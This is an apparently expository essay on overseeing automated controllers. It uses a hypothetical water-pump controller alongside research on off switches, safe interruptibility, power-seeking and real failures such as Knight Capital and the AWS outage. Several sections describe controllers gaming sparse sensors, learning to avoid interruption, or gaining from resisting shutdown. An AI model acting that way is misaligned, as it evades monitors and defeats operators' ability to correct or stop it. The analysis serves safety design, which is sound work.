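Following Ngo's distinction, the town could check the controller by placing two portable pressure loggers at random among the 35 unmeasured points each month and keeping their readings out of the controller's score. If schedule B were running, the loggers would have about a 17 per cent chance of finding at least one of its three low-pressure points in the first month, and about an 89 per cent chance within a year. The check would become less independent if engineers retrained the controller after every bad reading until the readings looked good, which is Christiano's worry on a small scale.

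Permanent sensors also help, but less than one might expect. If schedule B's low points were scattered at random, 5 sensors would miss all three about 66 per cent of the time and 25 sensors only 4.6 per cent of the time. But the controller compares many schedules. Suppose there are 20 cheap schedules, each with three low points in independent places. The chance that at least one of them escapes all 25 sensors is

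1 − (1 − 0.046)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 61 per cent,

and the controller would favour the one that escaped. The simulator can calculate the pressure at all 40 points, so the town could include every point in the training score without buying any sensors. It would then depend on the simulator being accurate.

Complete measurement isn't enough if the penalty is too small. With all 40 points in the score, schedule B scores 930 plus three penalties. At a penalty of 20, it scores 990 and still ranks ahead of schedule A. The penalty has to exceed 70 ÷ 3, or about 23.3, for A to rank ahead. A fixed constraint instead rules out any schedule that breaks the pressure limit, however much it saves. Engineers use such constraints in real cooling controllers (see *Engineered limits in place of a human supervisor*).

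The controller's objective covers only the pressure at 40 points. The town also cares about pipe wear, the age of the water, the fire reserve and perhaps pump noise at night, and someone will probably forget to include something. But the controller can only switch pumps on and off, so its direct effects have to pass through the water, the equipment or the power supply. Engineers can examine each of these in turn, and they already know a great deal about how pumps cause harm.

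Designers can't complete the list in the same way for pricing software, even though it has just as little authority. It can only change a price, but the consequences depend on how rivals and customers respond, and the rivals may also be using software that learns. The list would be longer still for a general model told to run the whole utility well. It could defer repairs, raise water bills or argue for weaker safety standards, and its designers would have to anticipate every method it might discover.

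## When a system cannot be corrected or stopped

The oversight argument's third premise is that people may be unable to correct or stop an advanced AI. Engineers can fit an off switch to almost anything, so the dispute is mainly about whether a capable system would interfere with the switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry that a system will resist being switched off to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful step towards most goals. Co-author Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee robot needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, only the ability to work out that it will deliver no coffee once it is off. The same reasoning applies to correction, because a robot retrained to make tea will also stop fetching coffee.

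### What staying on is worth

Suppose a controller earns 10 points a day, and at the end of each day there is a 0.1 chance that somebody shuts it down for good. Its discount factor is 0.95, so a point tomorrow counts for 0.95 of a point today. If V is the total it can expect, then

V = 10 + 0.95 × 0.9 × V,

which gives V = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 69. Now suppose the controller can pay 5 points once to remove the risk of shutdown. Its expected total becomes

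10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) − 5 = 200 − 5 = 195.

Giving up points to stay on is clearly better for the controller, and would still be better at a loss of up to about 131 points. Its objective contains only points, but it has to stay on to collect them.

The incentive vanishes if any one of three things is true:

- The controller optimises one step only. It then compares 10 points today with 10 − 5 = 5, and doesn't pay.
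- It does not represent shutdown. It then expects 200 points if it does nothing and 195 if it pays, so paying looks like a waste.
- It has no action that affects shutdown. Its expected total is then 69 whatever it does.

A short horizon also helps, even if it is longer than one step. With these numbers, paying is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above two-thirds.

The small pump controller does well on all three counts. Its objective covers one day's costs, so a shutdown next week does not affect its score. If nobody ever switched it off in the simulator where it trained, it has no representation of shutdown. And it can only switch pumps, none of which is connected to the off switch.

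But its actions could still affect how often people intervene. Suppose operators take over whenever a tank runs low, and the controller learns from the nights when they do. It might learn to keep the tank just above the level at which they step in. The town mostly wants this, since operators step in for good reasons. But if they rely on the five pressure sensors to decide when to step in, the controller could avoid interventions by keeping those readings normal while pressure fell elsewhere.

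A system can also have an incentive to seek shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* points out that if shutdown counts as a score of zero, an agent that expects to score below zero gains by getting itself turned off. The town's controller is scored on costs, perhaps 1,000 a day. If its designers forgot to count costs while it was switched off, a day of shutdown would get a perfect score.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

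A system can learn to avoid interruption by trial and error. In one of the gridworlds, an agent has to pass through a warehouse corridor to reach its goal. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent there until the run ends. A longer path takes the agent over a button that disables the freezing. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. A run lasts up to 100 steps, so a frozen agent finishes with about −100 points. The detour to the button adds only a few steps, so taking it greatly raises the agent's average score.

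With enough experience of both routes, this agent can learn which one scores better, even though it has no concept of a person or an off switch. A limited model of the world therefore gives weaker protection if a controller can reach such a button.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which learning methods avoid this bias. In their example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it comes to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. To allow this, they treat an interruption as a temporary override of the learner's actions instead of as part of its task.

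Whether the override then affects learning depends on how the method updates its estimates. Q-learning, the method used in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments, uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent doesn't take it. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 20, and half the time an operator forces one worth 2. Q-learning still uses 20, but Sarsa uses 11 on average, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where operators intervene. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and state that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

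The proof for Q-learning has demanding assumptions. There must be finitely many situations, each reachable from every other, and the agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often. To allow this exploration, the agent sometimes carries on after a person presses the button, and the chance that it obeys rises towards 1 only over time. Few utilities would accept an off switch that works only some of the time. The result also doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because a system that is off for good can't reach any other situation. The proof also assumes that the designers specified the right reward.

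The choice of training method still matters to a buyer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible without modification. A utility can avoid the problem by training its controller in a simulator and stopping all learning before installation. The controller then can't learn from being overridden, but it also can't adapt when the town grows.

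### A robot with a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a robot that could disable its off switch might have a reason not to. They modeled this as a game in which the robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the human decide.

Suppose a controller has found an unusual schedule that has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100 to the town and a 20 per cent chance of costing it 200. The average values of its options are:

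- Act at once: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Propose the schedule to an engineer who approves it only if it is good: 0.8 × 100 = 80.

The engineer's veto is worth 40 to the controller because it removes the bad cases. The paper proves that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot is also unsure whether the action will turn out well or badly.

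But engineers make mistakes. If this one decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 120q − 40, which is better than acting at once only if q is above two-thirds. A controller that was certain the schedule was good would gain nothing by asking and would lose something whenever the engineer wrongly refused. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

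They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to wait = σ² × R − |μ| × C.

R measures how strongly the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, averaged over the robot's belief. C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as uncertainty about the objective grows, and less attractive when the human's decisions have little to do with the action's value.

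The model covers a single decision in which the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's choice. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants also does less useful work, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

None of this describes the small pump controller, which optimizes a fixed score and has no estimate of what the engineer wants. If it could raise its score by disabling its off switch, its objective would give it no reason to leave the switch alone, so the town relies on the controller being unable to disable it. A language model could represent the engineer's wishes, but the paper does not show how to train one to be uncertain about them in the right way.

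### Do most goals favour staying on?

The shutdown calculation used one objective, while *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers many. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by the best score an agent could get from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose a system can end up permanently off or in any of three running states, and maximises only its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in 6. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75 per cent of cases. With 99 running states, it avoids shutdown in 99 per cent. The theorem extends this to more complicated environments. If one choice leads to a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of the set another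 choice leads to, then at least half of the ways of swapping rewards between states make the larger set at least as good as the other.

The result covers optimal policies in finite environments, and the theorem used for shutdown assumes that only long-run average reward matters. Turner and colleagues accept that trained systems are rarely optimal, that agents can't observe everything in most real tasks, and that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also point out that designers don't choose reward functions at random. This last point is decisive for pumps because the town has the controller's actual score and can check whether it rewards staying on, so a statement about most possible scores adds little.

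The theorem is more useful when nobody can say what a system's goals are, as with a large language model. Even there, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting reward functions tells us much. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent could count sheep but never leave. In the simple example, with 3 running states and 300 sheep-counting ones, the best policy would be to count sheep for 99 per cent of reward functions. If we accept this result, resistance to shutdown is easy to fix. We might instead reject it because an agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the fact that "off" is one state was never good evidence that an agent would avoid it.

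Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things too. He mainly targets the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The premise about stopping a system requires much less, since a controller that kept itself running for one extra night could do serious damage without seeking any wider power. But his sheep example also applies to this weaker premise.

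*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to a broader class of decision-makers. It also reports that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise their reward, and it leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### How goal-directed are real systems?

The theorems describe systems that always take the best available action. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that real systems need not behave much like this. No physical system can maximise perfectly, because the computation is intractable, and many useful systems fall far short of it. Her examples range from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

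Near the thermostat end of the spectrum, she imagines a machine made of a vast number of rules such as "if X, then do Y". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded. The trained pump network is roughly such a machine. An optimising process produced its rules, so they may include a learned habit of avoiding interruption, as in the warehouse, but the network won't invent a way to disable its off switch when somebody tries to use it.

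Grace also questions whether buyers will want stronger maximisers. If small errors in a maximiser's goal are as damaging as the standard argument claims, its owners will suffer too, and should prefer something milder. She compares them to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Even a strong maximiser has little use for extra resources if its goal is short-term, just as someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game saving up for chess lessons.

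In 2022 she guessed that current training produced something closer to a bundle of reflexes than a maximiser, but she was unsure and said that present systems weren't the concern. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes how, in 2026, agents built on general models exceeded the scope their developers had authorised. This makes it harder to assume that such systems will stay within a role, but it doesn't show that the agents were trying to avoid shutdown.

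These objections are stronger for narrow controllers than for general agents. A utility company can give a narrow controller a one-day objective, fixed rules and a short list of actions. If it used a language model instead, it would be relying on learned behavior that nobody chose for the job.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A system can be hard to stop even if it has no goal. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which followed a fixed rule written by engineers. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March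 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The pilots had several ways to intervene, and official investigations describe how each fell short. Switches on the control wheel could move the tail back, but MCAS started again about five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling back on the control column, which interrupted a runaway tail on earlier 737s, did not interrupt MCAS. Two cutout switches would have disconnected the motor, but the Lion Air crew, whose manuals didn't mention MCAS, never used them. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, a different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault, used the cutout switches, and landed safely.

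Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. In terms of the time test for intervention, the engineers had assumed an optimistic decision time.

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS from moving the tail further but left it badly out of position. At the aircraft's speed, they couldn't turn the manual wheel that should have moved the tail back. They appear to have reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

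Switching off a pump controller would likewise not refill any tank it had already drained. The town should therefore test the controller's off switch in the conditions where someone would need it, such as a low tank and a false sensor reading. It should count the test as passed only when the network has recovered.

### Stop commands that miss queued work

Software can continue a job after the program that ordered it has stopped. Suppose the controller sends eight hours of settings to timers at four pumps at 10 p.m., with one setting per pump for each half-hour. An operator stops the controller just before 11 p.m. Each timer has carried out 2 of its 16 settings, so 56 settings remain across the four pumps, and the pumps will follow them all night unless someone also cancels them.

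The problem is worse for agents built on language models, because they can pass work to other programs. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that such an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use the tools. In an example from Gulf News, stopping an agent may not stop a payment if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. Gulf News also reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that an emergency control may have to cut network access and the agent's links to the computers running its model.

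In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone independently checks that the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials no longer work, any tasks it delegated have ended, and the logs recorded what happened. He also recommends credentials that expire at a set time, with the same limits on every delegated task. He makes a similar case to water companies in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

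These opinion pieces don't measure how often stop commands fail this way. But the mechanism is ordinary, and the drill is cheap enough that a utility needn't wait for better evidence to run it.

Cancelling everything can be dangerous too. If one of the 56 remaining commands would have turned a pump off at two in the morning, deleting that command leaves the pump running, and the tank may overflow. A stop command for physical equipment therefore has to specify what each device should do next. A pump, for example, might return to the old rules, which react to the tank's level, instead of staying in its last state.

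### When nobody can run the plant by hand

A working off switch may still be unusable because people depend on the system it shuts down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* lists this among the obstacles to a general off switch for AI, since shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

A water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, avoided this problem in November 2023. Drawing on US government documents, Hammer recounts in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that attackers got into the station's controller, so the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. They could do so because they had only one station to run and still had staff who knew how. Hammer also says that remote connections let two people run a plant that once needed six. His newsletter is a weak source for that figure, but saving labor is a common reason to automate.

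Suppose the town has six pumping stations. Without the controller or the old automatic rules, somebody has to visit each station every three hours, and a visit takes 45 minutes including the drive. One person can therefore cover four stations, and covering all six takes two people. The town had two people on each night shift before automation but now has one, so switching everything to manual would leave two stations unattended. By cutting a night job that had become unnecessary, the town unintentionally lost its ability to do without the controller.

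The remaining operator may also be out of practice (see *How well people supervise automation*). These losses affect the decision to switch the controller off. An engineer who suspects a fault at midnight has to weigh the uncertain harm of leaving it on against a certain shortage of staff if it goes off. Leaving it on until morning may be sensible on most nights, but it means a faulty controller can keep running even though everyone has the authority to stop it.

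The town can reduce its dependence by keeping a simpler automatic controller ready to take over (see *Engineered limits in place of a human supervisor*). It can also practice running the pumps by hand. According to Hammer, US federal rules already require gas pipeline operators to have a rehearsed fallback to manual operation. A practice night every few months, with only the staff normally on duty, would show how many stations they could keep going. If they could manage only four, the town would have to pay for a second person on call or accept that it could not fully switch off the controller at night.

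## When a local failure spreads through infrastructure

The oversight argument's fourth premise is that some failures are too large, or too hard to undo, for people to learn from them by trial and error. In the usual argument about advanced AI, the scale comes from capability, since a system that can plan around its operators could spread the harm itself and work against anyone trying to contain it. The small pump controller can't do this, but even a very simple system can do great harm if enough other things depend on it. For example, a program that only updates a list of network addresses can disrupt thousands of businesses if they need an address from that list.

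The harm from a failure that spreads through infrastructure depends on how much else relies on the system that fails. Drexler's bounded services limit what each system does, but not how much relies on it.

Trial and error also works badly when the failures that matter are rare. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that average performance is a weak guide to high-stakes operations, because rare conditions can account for most of the cost to society. Suppose a controller saves a town $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, but once in 50 years causes a failure that costs $3 million. The failure costs $60,000 a year on average, so the town loses money overall, even though the controller saves it money in 49 years out of 50.

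### Perrow on complexity and coupling

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have accidents however many safeguards engineers add. He blamed two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or immediately understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly changes many others. In a system with both properties, operators have little time to diagnose faults that are hard to understand.

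Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course summary of his book, the accident began when two cooling pumps stopped, probably because a small water leak caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two warning lights. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. Its indicator showed only that the control system had sent a command to close it, so the operators had no direct sign that it was still open. Over 140 minutes, the reactor lost a third of its coolant through that valve. Any one of these faults would have been manageable, but they all occurred within 13 seconds.

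Safeguards can add to a system's complexity. In 1966 a piece of metal broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had fitted the piece as an extra safety feature. Perrow concluded that nobody should build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), accept that complexity and coupling increase risk but deny that they make accidents inevitable. Perrow's ratings of whole industries don't fit their accident records. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated mining fairly low, but it has a long history of deaths. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's coupling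 partly from its accident rate, which would make the argument circular.

Dulac and colleagues treat coupling as a property of a particular design. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and leaving enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. Other researchers cited air traffic control as proof that a well-run organisation can make even a tightly coupled system safe. Dulac and colleagues reply that a loosely coupled system can't prove this, and that its good record tends to support Perrow.

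The critics' version is more useful for pumps because it directs attention to the tank, where stored water keeps a pumping fault from immediately becoming a shortage. But designers often choose tight coupling because it is more efficient, and a controller that minimises cost will tend to do the same. In the earlier example, the tank held 600 cubic metres above its fire reserve, which gave the town six hours to respond to idle pumps. If the controller learned to let the tank fall to 100 cubic metres above the reserve each evening while waiting for cheap electricity, a pump failure at that point would leave the town one hour. The controller would have tightened the coupling without anyone changing the network, and engineers would have to give up some of the savings to loosen it.

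### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of old code on its computers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done this, counting the shares traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything restarted it after that, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

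In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

- From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them.
- At 9:30 the market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, and the eighth began sending orders without stopping.
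- While the router kept trading, staff searched for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.
- After about 45 minutes Knight stopped the orders. It had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

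The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate implied by the final positions, the firm would have passed $2 million in about a second. No person could have met the time-to-intervene condition for that limit, but an automatic block could have.

People still had two chances to intervene. They had 89 minutes before the market opened to read an email and disconnect the router. After it opened, the loss grew by about $10 million a minute on average, so even a ten-minute response might have prevented most of it. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and its monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits.

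In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on market access.

The case gives mixed support to the fourth premise. Investigators could reconstruct the failure in detail, and other brokers could learn from it. But Knight had already survived a smaller failure and drawn too narrow a lesson from it. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that desk's system but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

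### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Many of its services depend on one of its databases, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Two programs keep these addresses current. The Planner writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three independent copies of the Enactor apply them.

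AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how two Enactors, here called A and B, erased the database's address in Northern Virginia:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and B applied one of them.
3. A finally applied its old plan over the newer one. Its earlier check was out of date.
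4. B cleared away old plans, including the one A had just applied. This left the address empty.

The deletion also left the software unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS had installed three Enactors for resilience, but this fault could occur only because there was more than one, which is the kind of accident Perrow warned about.

| Pacific time | What happened |
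| --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | Programs can't find the database |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the problem to the address |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit requests and begin restarting the system that manages AWS's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | That system recovers, but a backlog of network settings starts to build up |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic function that is removing healthy equipment |
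| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers fixed the original fault in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. The server-management system has to renew a record for every physical server, and many records had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish, and its retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Once new servers could start, automatic health checks tested some of them before their network settings had arrived, and removed working equipment that appeared to have failed.

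Nobody had time to prevent the deletion, but people could do a great deal afterwards, partly because they could switch the automation off. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault, and the software did not interfere with the shutdown.

The harm went well beyond one database. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Customers outside Virginia could not use some logins for over an hour because a data-analysis service looked up their accounts in Virginia. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), the messaging app Signal was down for hours. AWS's summary gives no figure for the cost. Looser coupling protected some customers. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage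 restarted a debate about whether to spread services across regions or leave the public cloud.

AWS has a policy of publishing the causes of its largest failures and its planned remedies, as it did here. One remedy limits how much equipment a single load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can take out of service when health checks fail. People could learn from this outage even though it was very large. Learning might help less after a water system's worst failures, because engineers can repair a controller that spread contaminated water but can't undo the deaths it caused. The fourth premise therefore applies to a narrow system when its position makes even one failure unacceptable.

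### RAND's power-grid simulations

Engineers can test a controller thoroughly on its own and still miss problems that appear only when many operators use similar software. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility for the research organisation RAND in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*.

They adapted an existing game-theory model of a power grid. Generators choose how much electricity to produce, and "load aggregators", which supply consumers, choose how much to take. Each tries to maximise its own payoff. The score for the whole grid is

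benefit from consumption − cost of generation − penalty × gap between supply and demand.

At each step in the model, one randomly chosen operator reconsiders its choice. The operator favours actions with high payoffs but occasionally picks a poor one. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to e<sup>T × payoff</sup>, so a higher T makes the best action more likely.

The researchers represented AI in the simulation by giving some operators one of four advantages: a wider choice of actions, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications, or a stronger tendency to pick the best action. The simulation contained no AI software. They tested each advantage separately, giving it to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 generators and the same number of aggregators. They also tried giving it to about six operators of only one kind. They ran each combination 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

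Only the wider choice of actions caused the grid's score to decline. With few adopters, the score rose and stayed high. As the number of adopters increased, the score rose faster, but in more of the runs it then fell to a much lower level and stayed there.

Suppose, for example, that every generator is producing 50 megawatts. The only options for a generator without AI are 45, 50 and 55 megawatts, so its worst mistake is 5 megawatts, which a neighbour can correct in one turn. With AI, the options range from 0 to 100. If the AI occasionally picks 0, a neighbour that moves 5 megawatts at a time needs ten turns to make up the difference, and another operator may make a mistake in the meantime.

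A RAND article for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by operators with AI. But the model doesn't represent confusion, and the paper says the operators without AI kept the grid stable because their mistakes were small. When the researchers restricted the operators with AI to small changes too, the grid stabilized, but it scored lower than it had when a few operators used AI without that restriction.

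The paper gives no exact threshold for instability. It describes the grid as stable with six adopters of each kind, but the graph it cites is for three, and elsewhere it lists six among the unstable cases. Its conclusion says only that the grid scored best when AI-enabled operators were in the minority.

Other limits are more serious. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results, and they tested only one decision algorithm. Their model can't represent an overloaded line or a cascading blackout. RAND released the study as a working paper, without formal peer review. Because of these limits, a grid operator can't use the study to determine how many AI systems are too many. But it does show how a trial with three adopters could go well without revealing what happens with twelve. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or limiting AI to places where its mistakes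 can't have a disproportionate effect.

### The same fault at 100 plants

In RAND's model, one operator's mistake affects the others through the grid. Unconnected sites can also fail together if they share a flaw. Engineers call this common-cause failure, a term that also covers components that fail at once from a shared cause. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The first seal's failure led to the second's. Confidence in the second seal had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

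Suppose 100 water plants each have a 0.01 chance of a serious controller failure in a year, and the region has enough repair crews for nine. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k plants fail is

(number of ways to choose k plants from 100) × 0.01<sup>k</sup> × 0.99<sup>100 − k</sup>.

Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives the chance that ten or more plants fail, which is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 plants instead run the same model, and their only risk is one flaw that has a 0.01 chance of stopping them all, the chance that ten or more fail is 1 in 100, about 130,000 times higher. Each plant's risk and the regional average of one failure a year are the same in both cases.

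| Arrangement | Chance of a year with no failures | Chance that 10 or more plants fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 37% | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One-tenth of each plant's risk is shared | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two models with unrelated flaws, 50 plants each | 98% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One model with a single shared flaw | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

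Even when nine-tenths of the risk is independent, the shared tenth accounts for almost all of the risk of a regional failure. The shared model also looks safest in an ordinary year. It has about a 90 per cent chance of running for a decade without a failure, so the region would probably have no small failures to learn from before the large one.

The last row is an extreme case, because plants with the same flaw fail together only if something triggers it everywhere at once. A flaw that appears only when a particular pump breaks would affect one town at a time, and the supplier could warn the others. But a heatwave, a faulty update or the loss of a shared cloud service could affect every town at once. A language model could extend the problem beyond water, since hospitals and banks might rely on the same model from the same provider.

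A supplier can reduce the risk from updates by installing each one at a few plants first, but this won't catch faults that appear only after the trial. Knight had also installed its new code in stages over several days, but the server it missed did no damage until the first orders using the reused setting arrived.

As the table shows, buying from two suppliers cuts the chance of losing every plant from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but doubles the chance of losing at least 50. That trade is worthwhile if the region could cope with 50 failures, but not if it could cope with only nine. The benefit also shrinks if both suppliers trained their models in the same simulator or built them on the same general model. Using a single model also has the advantage that experience from one plant can improve all the others.

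A town choosing a controller has little reason to consider the risk it shares with its neighbours, because its own risk is 1 in 100 whatever they buy. It may prefer the popular product because that has the longest record. RAND's *The use of AI for improving energy security* lists dependence on particular suppliers among the risks of AI in power grids, and a buyer locked in to one can't easily switch once the danger becomes clear. A regulator that kept a register of the model, version and cloud service each plant uses could see the shared risk before the towns committed to a supplier.

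## How well people supervise automation

People often ask for a person to watch an automated system that worries them. That person makes the system safer by catching its mistakes, but can also make it less safe by overruling good decisions or by giving everyone else a reason to be less careful. Researchers have studied these supervisors for decades, mostly on narrow systems such as autopilots and process plants.

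### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the work they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to include faults that nobody could write rules for. The operator also loses the practice that routine work used to provide.

Suppose the town's pump controller makes 48 decisions a day and an operator has to step in once in every 10,000 decisions, or about once in seven months. If four operators share the shifts equally, each steps in about once every two years and three months. If the controller becomes ten times more reliable, each steps in about once every 23 years. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

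An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new output level with few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the corrections were clumsy. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken by an alarm at three in the morning doesn't have that time, so the 20 minutes allowed earlier for waking up, logging in and finding the fault may be too short.

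Watching more closely does little to help. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

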